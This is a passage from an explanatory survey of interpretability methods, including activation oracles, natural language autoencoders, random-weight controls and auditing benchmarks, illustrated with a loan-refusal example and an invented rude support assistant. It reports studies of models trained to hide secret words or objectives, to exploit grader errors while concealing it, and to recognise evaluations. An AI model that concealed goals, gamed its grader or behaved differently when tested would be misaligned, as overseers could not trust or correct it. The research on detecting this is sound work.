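3. Run the oracle and, after its second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Read the answer.

The addition in step 3 follows the rule

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

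where v is the recorded activation, h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The rule keeps the direction of v but gives it the length of h. This lets the oracle read vectors from any layer, or the difference between two vectors, without further adjustment. It also discards the length of v, so a tiny difference between two models looks as large to the oracle as an important one.

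Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers, from three tasks:

- answering questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, such as what tone it was told to use;
- answering yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive;
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones.

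The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Adding it to the mixture improved most results, even when the total number of examples stayed the same. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

The main tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. The oracles' training included activations from the original models but none from the fine-tuned ones. Some of the fine-tuned models gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. For models that followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, the figures were 59% and 52%. However, on one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than a simple prompting method that made the model continue a user's message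 beginning with words such as "The secret is".

A test closer to a safety audit used models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the activations before and after fine-tuning, and another model used its answers to infer what had changed. The average score was 2 out of 5, where 2 means identifying the subject of the fine-tuning and higher scores require identifying that something is wrong with the model. A specialised method that needs tuning for each task scored about the same. Most of the fine-tuned models behaved normally on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible. The result shows that an oracle can detect what a model was trained on, but it is weak evidence that an oracle can detect bad intentions.

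The oracles are also poorly calibrated. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it expresses 70% confidence. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they report that the oracles often give an answer even when confidence is low. About four in five answers on the secret-word test were wrong, and the wording would have given a user little help in telling them from the right ones.

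### Whether an activation adds anything to the text

An oracle could do well by recovering the input text from the activations and then answering as any reader of that text would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this problem, which it calls text inversion. If an oracle reports that the applicant has a short employment record, the bank learns only what was already in the prompt, not whether the model used the record.

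That study tested for text inversion by fine-tuning models on invented facts about fictional people and then giving them prompts containing only a person's name. Nobody can infer a favourite food from a name, so a correct answer has to draw on what the model learned in training. Karvonen and colleagues report that the study's verbalizers did not do significantly better than chance.

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test, in which oracles answered questions about a person after a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracles were right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, while untrained copies of the open models were right about 5% of the time. So the oracles extracted some information that was not in the text.

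The low scores may partly reflect the activations rather than the oracles. In the earlier study, linear probes trained on a related dataset reached only 25%. A probe learns from labelled examples of the attribute, so if it does badly, the information may be faint or absent in those activations.

### Learning to describe by reconstruction

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. The question can also suggest an answer, so an oracle asked whether the model believes the user is Russian may simply guess. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both problems by asking no question. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of a verbalizer, which turns an activation into a short text, and a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Both begin as copies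 of the model under study. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Record an activation h at one layer of the model while it reads some text, and rescale h to length 1.
2. Insert h in place of one token in a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and sample several descriptions from the verbalizer.
3. Give each description to the reconstructor, which predicts an activation ĥ from the words alone.
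4. Compute the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² and adjust the reconstructor to reduce it.
5. Use the same distance, with a minus sign, as the verbalizer's reward, so that descriptions that lead to good reconstructions become more likely.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if the activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

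This reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. When the researchers started from unmodified copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore gave both parts of the NLA a warm start by training them on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's word choices close to those it had learned in the warm start.

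An NLA's readable sentences could still contain a private code. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

Each NLA reads a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, and misses whatever is present only at other depths. In one audit of a model with a hidden objective, the objective appeared in descriptions from an NLA trained just before the midpoint, but not in those from one trained two-thirds of the way through. Describing one activation also takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe every token of a long conversation.

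### What the descriptions led researchers to find

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, for which attribution graphs had shown that an older Claude model chose its rhyme in advance. In Claude Opus 4.6, the description at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original vector from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

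This links the description to the output, but the added vector might make the model write "mouse" whatever it had planned. Another experiment is less open to this problem. The instructions to Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, odd answers became more common than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't mention any odd number, so it can't have worked by promoting a particular answer. The setting is fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

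The most useful case concerned early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation where the model switched to Russian, the descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the switch, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't prevent the switch. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This discovery is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the descriptions had suggested something specific to look for in the training data. Training the model again without those examples would test directly whether they caused the switching.

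Descriptions also helped in a test where an auditing model had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had trained that version to exploit supposed errors in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the auditing model found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

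Many details in the descriptions are false. At the line break of the couplet, for instance, the verbalizer quoted earlier sentences that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

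### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more fundamental than invented details. A good reconstruction shows that a sentence contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the sentence correctly describes what the activation does.

Suppose an NLA has to describe a small set of activations from the bank's model, and only one comes from a letter about a short employment record. Any sentence that mentions such a record is then enough for the reconstructor to return the right vector. Suppose also that the model represents the record at this point but will refuse the loan because of the applicant's debt.

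| Description | Reconstruction error | What should happen to refusals if the bank removes the employment information from the activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Short employment record" | 0 | No prediction |
| "Short employment record, which is why the model will refuse" | 0 | They should fall |
| "Short employment record, which has no effect on the refusal" | 0 | They should stay the same |

The sentence that gives the employment record as the reason is false, but it identifies the activation perfectly and gets the same score as the true one. The bank has to intervene to find the error. If it removes the employment information, samples 100 letters and still gets 70 refusals, as before, the record was not the reason.

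In a real NLA, the extra words would shift the reconstructed vector a little. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the words then raise the score if they move the vector closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

The edited descriptions of the rhyme and the reward are interventions of the kind the bank would need. They show more than a reconstruction score could, because the edits might have left the model's behaviour unchanged. Šekrst and Geld reply that this evidence comes from steering the model, not from the reconstruction. They also doubt that the reward experiment reveals a belief. The added vector may carry the content of the edit, so the model responds as if the prompt had stated that even numbers are penalised. The experiment shows that something at that token affects the choice of number, but it may not be a belief.

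The same doubt applies to evidence that models recognise tests without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled descriptions at 50 tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation if any description mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic reports that this happened on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. This share also fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial wording or the format of a test would change in the same way. The results therefore support the claim that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not that it thinks "I am being tested".

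Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are missing where people most want to use NLAs, such as for detecting deception, because nobody can observe the model's real beliefs. This is partly right, but researchers can still test what an explanation predicts about behaviour without observing beliefs. For example, if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition should change its behaviour.

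### How much truth a good reconstruction needs

Several experiments suggest that this problem occurs in practice. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in which Claude's summaries for the warm start were deliberately false.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Claims about the text judged true |
|---|---|---|
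| Claude's ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Summaries written to be false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The reconstructions were almost equally good, although nearly everything the second NLA wrote was false. Training had also made the ordinary NLA less truthful than it was after the warm start, when 21% of its claims were true. The reconstructions may have been so similar because a few true words identify the activation and the rest of the description adds little. Even when Claude was told to write falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that last word, reached 0.67.

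These figures probably overstate the problem for larger models. The same post reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes, 28% about names and 24% about details were true. Yet the Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either small model's NLA, so a higher FVE does not mean more accurate descriptions.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested separately whether a description identifies its activation and whether its claims are true. Both tests gave the reconstructor pairs of descriptions and checked which one produced a vector closer to the real activation. The activation's own description produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons with a description of an activation from another conversation. It did so only 60.2% of the time when compared with a copy of itself in which one claim had been made false. With a sample size of 35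 and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that difference from 50% could be chance.

The test has a weakness, because Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's descriptions as true. If a claim was already false, there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor it over the falsehood that replaced it. Still, Šekrst and Geld would expect this pattern of perfect retrieval and near-random detection of false claims.

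There is some evidence that a claim's truth affects the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld interpret this as evidence that the reconstructor relies more on claims close to the subject, and true claims tend to be closest. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment doesn't show how the reconstructor uses claims about what the model is doing.

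However, the words are not arbitrary labels. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested verbalizers on combinations of activations that were absent from the training data. For an analogy such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracted the one for "man". Across four open models, the descriptions named the target word, here "queen", 80% to 87% of the time, and almost never named the subtracted word. A verbalizer that had only memorised a sentence for each activation could not do this. The result answers only part of the objection, though, because "queen" identifies what the vector represents but not what the model uses it for.

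Šekrst and Geld suggest separating claims that identify an activation from claims about its function, and marking those about function as hypotheses until someone tests them. For the loan letter, the bank could delete "which is why the model will refuse" from the description and reconstruct the activation again. If the reconstructed vector doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. If it does, the bank can add the difference to the model's activation and count refusals.

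### Improved training, and what the descriptions still miss

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to correct some of these faults in an NLA for Qwen3-8B. Their verbalizer reads 28 layers instead of one, and a summary vector computed from earlier tokens. At the end of training, they briefly added a reward from Claude Opus 4.8 for true claims and a penalty for false ones. The changes improved most of their test results, and the final step made claims about the text substantially more accurate. In an earlier attempt, they used the truth reward throughout training, and the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

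For the truth reward, Opus compares the description with the text and its likely continuations. It is instructed to ignore claims it can't check, including claims about the model's inner state. The reward can therefore train the verbalizer not to invent quotations, but it can't train it to give the correct reason for a loan refusal.

Bazzani and Mossing also offer new evidence that descriptions can reveal something that asking the model would not. They asked Qwen to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. They gave it either the text or descriptions of its own activations while reading the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 wordings of the question. Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the information was in the text, but Qwen could not report it reliably when asked.

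Part of the improvement may come from the warm start, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, wrote the summaries. The verbalizer may have learned from these summaries to draw conclusions that Qwen doesn't normally draw. But the verbalizer never saw the text, so the evidence for those conclusions had to be in the activations. This doesn't show whether Qwen used that evidence to write anything.

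Another of their tests comes closer to explaining an output. Qwen's prompt contained 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking the right option, then one for it to answer, where the square marked a wrong option. The researchers kept only the cases where Qwen got the last question wrong, and reran that question without its square. In half of these cases, Qwen then answered correctly, so the square had misled it. In the other half, it gave the same wrong answer. Opus had to use a description of the activation at the last square to tell which group a case belonged to.

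Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training rounds, and none of the changes to the NLA clearly helped. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related result from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), a study led by Adam Karvonen. It found that NLAs and other methods based on activations were no better than reading the conversation alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, the loan applicant could not learn from better descriptions whether a longer employment record would have changed the decision, and the bank would still have to change the prompt and run the model again to find out.

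On two other tests, including one on how Qwen solves mathematics problems without writing its steps, performance rose early and then fell while the reconstructions kept improving. This is probably because the description has limited space, so details that help rebuild the vector can displace details that a person would find more useful.

### The J-space

Some of what determines a model's output may be impossible to put into words, and verbalizers would miss it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model's hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other techniques may detect even if the model can't describe it.

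*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, studies what they call the J-space and suggests that this gap could be large. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability research, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human cognition in which a small amount of information becomes available to many mental processes at once.

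If this is right, a model's answers about itself would mostly concern the small reportable part. An NLA could in principle describe the rest too, because its reward covers the whole activation. But its verbalizer starts as a copy of the same model, so it may also describe the reportable part more easily. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, which could include automatic processing that affected the output. A representation that the model can report also need not be the one that determined its answer. The bank's model might be able to report the applicant's short employment record, yet have refused the loan because of a pattern in the prompt that never became reportable.

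## Testing an explanation and choosing a method

Every method described so far can produce a false explanation, and *Explainable Generative AI* found no standard framework for evaluating explanations of generative models. One procedure nevertheless works for all of them:

1. Write down what the explanation predicts before running anything, including what should stay the same.
2. Change the supposed cause, which may be a phrase in the prompt, a written step, a training document or an internal state, and measure the output.
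3. Make a comparable change that should have no effect, and measure again. This is the control.
4. Repeat both measurements over enough samples to rule out chance, then with other wordings. If the method involves training, repeat it with other random seeds.
5. Give the explanation to people who have not seen the results, and check whether they predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better than people without it.

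Writing down what an explanation predicts helps identify explanations that no result could prove wrong. "The model considered the applicant's overall situation" is compatible with any result, but "The short employment record raised the chance of refusal" would be false if refusals stayed at 70 in 100 when the record was made longer.

It also helps to produce the explanation several times before choosing one to test. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a model's self-explanations can vary between runs of the same prompt. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change the circuit, meaning the parts of a network that a method identifies as responsible for a behaviour.

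### Controls with random weights

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if one replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that a classifier supposedly relied on. Some popular methods produced much the same map after the weights were replaced. Such a map can look convincing because it outlines the object, but a classifier with random weights can't recognise objects.

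*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers marked words in a text and asked the language model whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

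With the largest model, labels for the trained and random networks scored about equally well. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input vector with new random noise every time the word occurred. Labels for the random network probably score well because it still represents different words differently. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "sailor", and the label "sailor" is correct even though the network has learned nothing about sailors.

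The features differed in a way that the scores did not reflect. In the random networks, features at every depth tended to respond to one word or a few, while in the trained networks, features in later layers responded to more varied words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The scores also separated trained networks from random ones better in the smallest models. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects real learning.

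In a less drastic control, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values, or to values near a random starting point. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for their labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. When the researchers used features to make targeted edits to the model's knowledge, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

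In one version, training could move each feature's direction as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Training could therefore determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length, so "random" somewhat overstates the restriction. Still, the editing result shows that an intervention can succeed even with heavily restricted features, so a successful intervention needs to be compared with a control.

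A network with random weights is of little use as a control in experiments on generated text, because it writes gibberish in which researchers can't count outcomes such as loan refusals. An unrelated phrase, an equally active feature or a random vector of the same length is a suitable control.

### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can also test a method on a model whose behaviour has a known cause because they built that cause in. They call such a model a model organism.

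In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. Teams who did not know this objective then tried to discover it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams identified it by inspecting active features from a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques used in the exercise.

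A single model can't show how well a technique works in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% when the investigator could also have the model continue many varied texts outside the chat format.

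Tools that read or changed the model's internal states helped with some models, but none matched the best text-based tools overall. Adding a vector meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced accurate evidence that didn't help, because the investigator rarely used the tool, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools.

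In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small model to answer yes or no to a description with ten fields, such as the price and colour of a car. Each copy followed its own exact rule, which used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned no explanation. An observer built from language models saw ten examples of a copy's answers and had to predict its other answers.

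| Information besides the ten examples | Accuracy, no explanation learned | Accuracy, true explanation learned | Accuracy, false explanation learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP, an attribution method based on gradients | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

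The first row is the control, in which the observer saw only the examples. The observer did just as well there as with sparse autoencoder features, so the 74.9% accuracy with those features doesn't show that they helped. RelP's scores depended mostly on whether the rule used a field, while scores from several other methods depended mostly on which field it was, whether or not the rule used it.

The test favours attribution, since the observer mainly has to find out which of ten named inputs matter. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing are meant for questions about internal concepts. Zhong and colleagues also used ready-made autoencoders for the original Gemma model, and these may lack features for a rule the model learned later. The results are therefore good evidence against using those two methods for this task, but weaker evidence against them in general.

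How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily a tool finds it. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small models harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average. They identified it only 10.8% of the time when it came from examples mixed into a normal stage of the model's original training, and 16.3% of the time when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

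Behaviours that nobody planted probably arise more like the habits learned from the mixed training data, so success rates on standard model organisms may be too optimistic. The training can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that the altered model should remain about as capable as the original, because otherwise a tool's results may not apply to capable models.

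### Whether an explanation helps an observer

Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers to new inputs. Mayne and colleagues measured it for self-explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures it with people as well as language models.

The new input has to be similar enough to the original for the explanation to apply. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that explains why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. If the next question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the observer also has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Their study avoided this problem by using closely matched cases.

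In that study, explanations helped observers predict every model's decisions, but newer results are less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, rather than yes-or-no decisions about patients or employees. Observers had to predict how edits to the prompt would affect the behaviour. Five observers of different strengths were tested, and explanations from models that hadn't been trained to explain themselves didn't improve predictions over seeing the conversation alone. A model trained to explain itself gave confident, specific explanations that helped weak observers but misled strong ones. The positive results from tables of patient data may therefore not extend to essays and conversations.

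An observer can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a classifier's labels. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, observers with no examples or explanations scored over 70%, which means they made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes too. Adding explanations usually changed little.

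Researchers sometimes replace labels such as "surgeon" with "Class 0" to stop observers from solving the task themselves. Poché and colleagues tried an explanation that merely linked Class 0 to the word "surgeon". It beat every real concept-based method because it revealed what the label stood for. They recommend including such an empty explanation as a control and using more cases where the classifier is wrong.

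When people make the predictions, it is safer to give the explanation to one group and not another than to test the same people twice, since they may improve through practice. A third group can receive a plausible but false explanation of the same length. If the model samples its output, people should predict how often a property will occur, because the next random draw is unpredictable even with a perfect explanation.

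### When several explanations pass the same tests

More than one explanation of a model can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tried every possible circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. When they matched the neurons in each circuit to logic gates, they found an average of 536 valid interpretations per circuit.

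One neuron can match several logic gates. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if "on" means an activation above 0.5, and AND if it means one above 1.5. Arguably the neuron just counts how many inputs are 1, and both labels partly describe that, so the total number of interpretations may overstate how many really compete.

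Interventions also failed to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested two different procedures for computing XOR by changing the network's internal states and checking whether it responded as each procedure predicted. Both procedures predicted the responses perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The median fell when a network had to compute several gates at once, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger but also perform far more tasks, so these experiments don't show how many rival explanations to expect for them.

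The result undermines any claim to have found the only mechanism, because if one circuit reproduces the bank's refusals, another may too. The finding that suppressing a feature lowers refusals from 70 to 40 is a measurement, so it still holds whichever explanation of the mechanism is right.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view that an explanation only has to predict or control a model's behaviour, so having several is not a problem. This view is reasonable for cases already tested. If two explanations predict different results for an untested input, the next experiment should use that input. Two explanations can also be compatible because they answer different questions, as when one links an output to a phrase in the prompt and another links it to a training document.

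### Comparing the methods

The best method to start with is usually the one that answers the question with the least computation. Asking a model for its reasons takes one run, whereas Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end GPU to train a single sparse autoencoder.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Rough cost | Typical failure and its visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
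| Changing the prompt and counting | Which words change how often a property occurs? | Text only | Often 100 runs per version | The edit itself disturbs the model: adding the same mask elsewhere has the same effect |
| Self-explanation | What reasons does the model give? | Text only | One run | It gives a false reason: changing the stated factor leaves the outputs the same |
| Prompt attribution | Which parts of the prompt made this response more probable? | Usually token probabilities, sometimes internals or text only | A few runs to millions | Repeated information scores near zero: removing every mention has a large effect |
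| Resampling written steps | Which step changed the final answer? | Text, and the ability to continue a partial response | Up to millions of tokens per response | The model restores the missing step: its content reappears later |
| Training data attribution | Which examples made this output more probable? | Parameters and training data | From one gradient per example to several training runs per output | The ranking is wrong: removing the top examples and retraining does no more than removing random ones |
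| Directions in an image generator | Which internal change adds an attribute? | Internal states | Thousands of pictures or more | The direction mixes attributes: glasses also make the face older |
| Sparse features and attribution graphs | Which internal concepts led to this token? | Internal states and a trained autoencoder or transcoder | Hours to thousands of GPU hours for training | The feature is irrelevant: suppressing an unrelated one has the same effect |
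| Verbalizers | What information does this activation contain? | Internal states and a trained verbalizer | Tens of GPU hours or more for training | It invents details: descriptions of neighbouring tokens disagree |

### An invented case: a support assistant that is sometimes rude

This case and all its numbers are invented. A company uses an open language model to answer customers' questions. One customer complains about the reply "I already answered that."

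**Choosing the target.** The company wants to know what makes a rude reply likely, not why the model chose those exact words. It replays the conversation 400 times with its usual sampling settings, and a classifier marks 48 of the replies (12%) as rude. Staff who label a sample of the replies without seeing the classifier's labels mostly agree with it. In other conversations, about 2% of replies are rude. The company can conclude that something about this conversation raises the chance of rudeness, although random sampling also helped determine this particular reply.

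The customer's message began "This is the third time I've asked", and the company's instructions to the model include "Do not repeat information". To find the words that influenced the output, the company replaces the prompt's sentences one at a time, then repeats the most promising tests with new samples.

| Change to the prompt | Rude replies in 400 | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the third time I've asked" becomes "I have a question" | 14 | The customer's sentence raises the rate in this conversation |
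| The same sentence becomes "I've asked twice before" | 46 | The exact wording probably matters little |
| "Do not repeat information" becomes "Use plain English" | 12 | The instruction also raises the rate, and the customer's sentence has little effect without it |
| An unrelated sentence becomes another unrelated sentence | 47 | Editing the prompt does not by itself make the replies politer |

To claim that repeated questions generally cause rudeness under this instruction, the company would have to make the same changes in many other conversations.

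**Checking a latent cause.** A sparse autoencoder feature labelled "hostile user" is active at the end of the customer's message. The company predicts that suppressing it will at least halve the number of rude replies without making the answers less accurate. With the feature suppressed, 18 of 400 replies are rude. When the company instead suppresses five unrelated but equally active features, one at a time, between 43 and 52 replies are rude. Accuracy is 90% throughout.

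The company can conclude that the feature affects rudeness in this conversation, but not that the model is annoyed, that no other feature contributes or that the label is right. Suppressing the feature would have had the same effect under any label, so the company tests the label on new messages. The feature is active for "Sorry to ask a third time, you've been so helpful" but inactive when a customer is insulting and asks only once, so "repeated question" is a better label.

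**Testing the explanation on people.** Sixty support workers see pairs of new conversations and guess which one leads to more rude replies.

| Explanation that the group received | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| "The assistant is rude to hostile customers" | 57% |
| "The assistant is rude when a customer repeats a question and its instructions forbid repetition" | 78% |

If the difference is larger than chance would produce among 60 people, the company can conclude that the last explanation helps staff predict the assistant's behaviour, and that the benefit comes from its content rather than from simply having an explanation.

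Finally, the company changes the instruction to "Repeat information if a customer asks again" and samples replies in 50 new conversations with repeated questions. The share of rude replies falls from 11% to 2%. This shows that the new instruction works in such conversations, which the company could have learned without looking inside the model.
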